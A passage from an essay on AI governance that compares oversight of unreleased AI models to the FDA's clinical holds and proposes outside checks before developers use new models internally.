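But withdrawal from the market may come too late. A company can use an unreleased model internally, including for AI research, whereas an unapproved drug has no effect while it is in storage. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, long before release. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, which it called Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. It had no plans to release the model and hadn't put it through the full set of pre-release tests. Even a regulator with the FDA's power over sales would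 have had no sale to block.

Drug law has a better precedent for this. A company needs the FDA's consent before it gives an experimental drug to its first patient, and the agency can impose a *clinical hold*, which stops a trial until the company fixes a problem. The equivalent for AI would be a check before a developer's own staff start using a new model widely. Developers would object that this slows their research, and it would, because its purpose is to make them wait until someone has checked the score.

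Without a law, a company could give the power away by contract, for example by promising not to use a new model internally until an outside checker had confirmed its score. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could already press for something like this. Its members have no financial stake in the company and help to choose its directors, and it can demand an outside audit of the risk reports. When the August report came out, The Next Web noted that the Trust had not asked for an audit.
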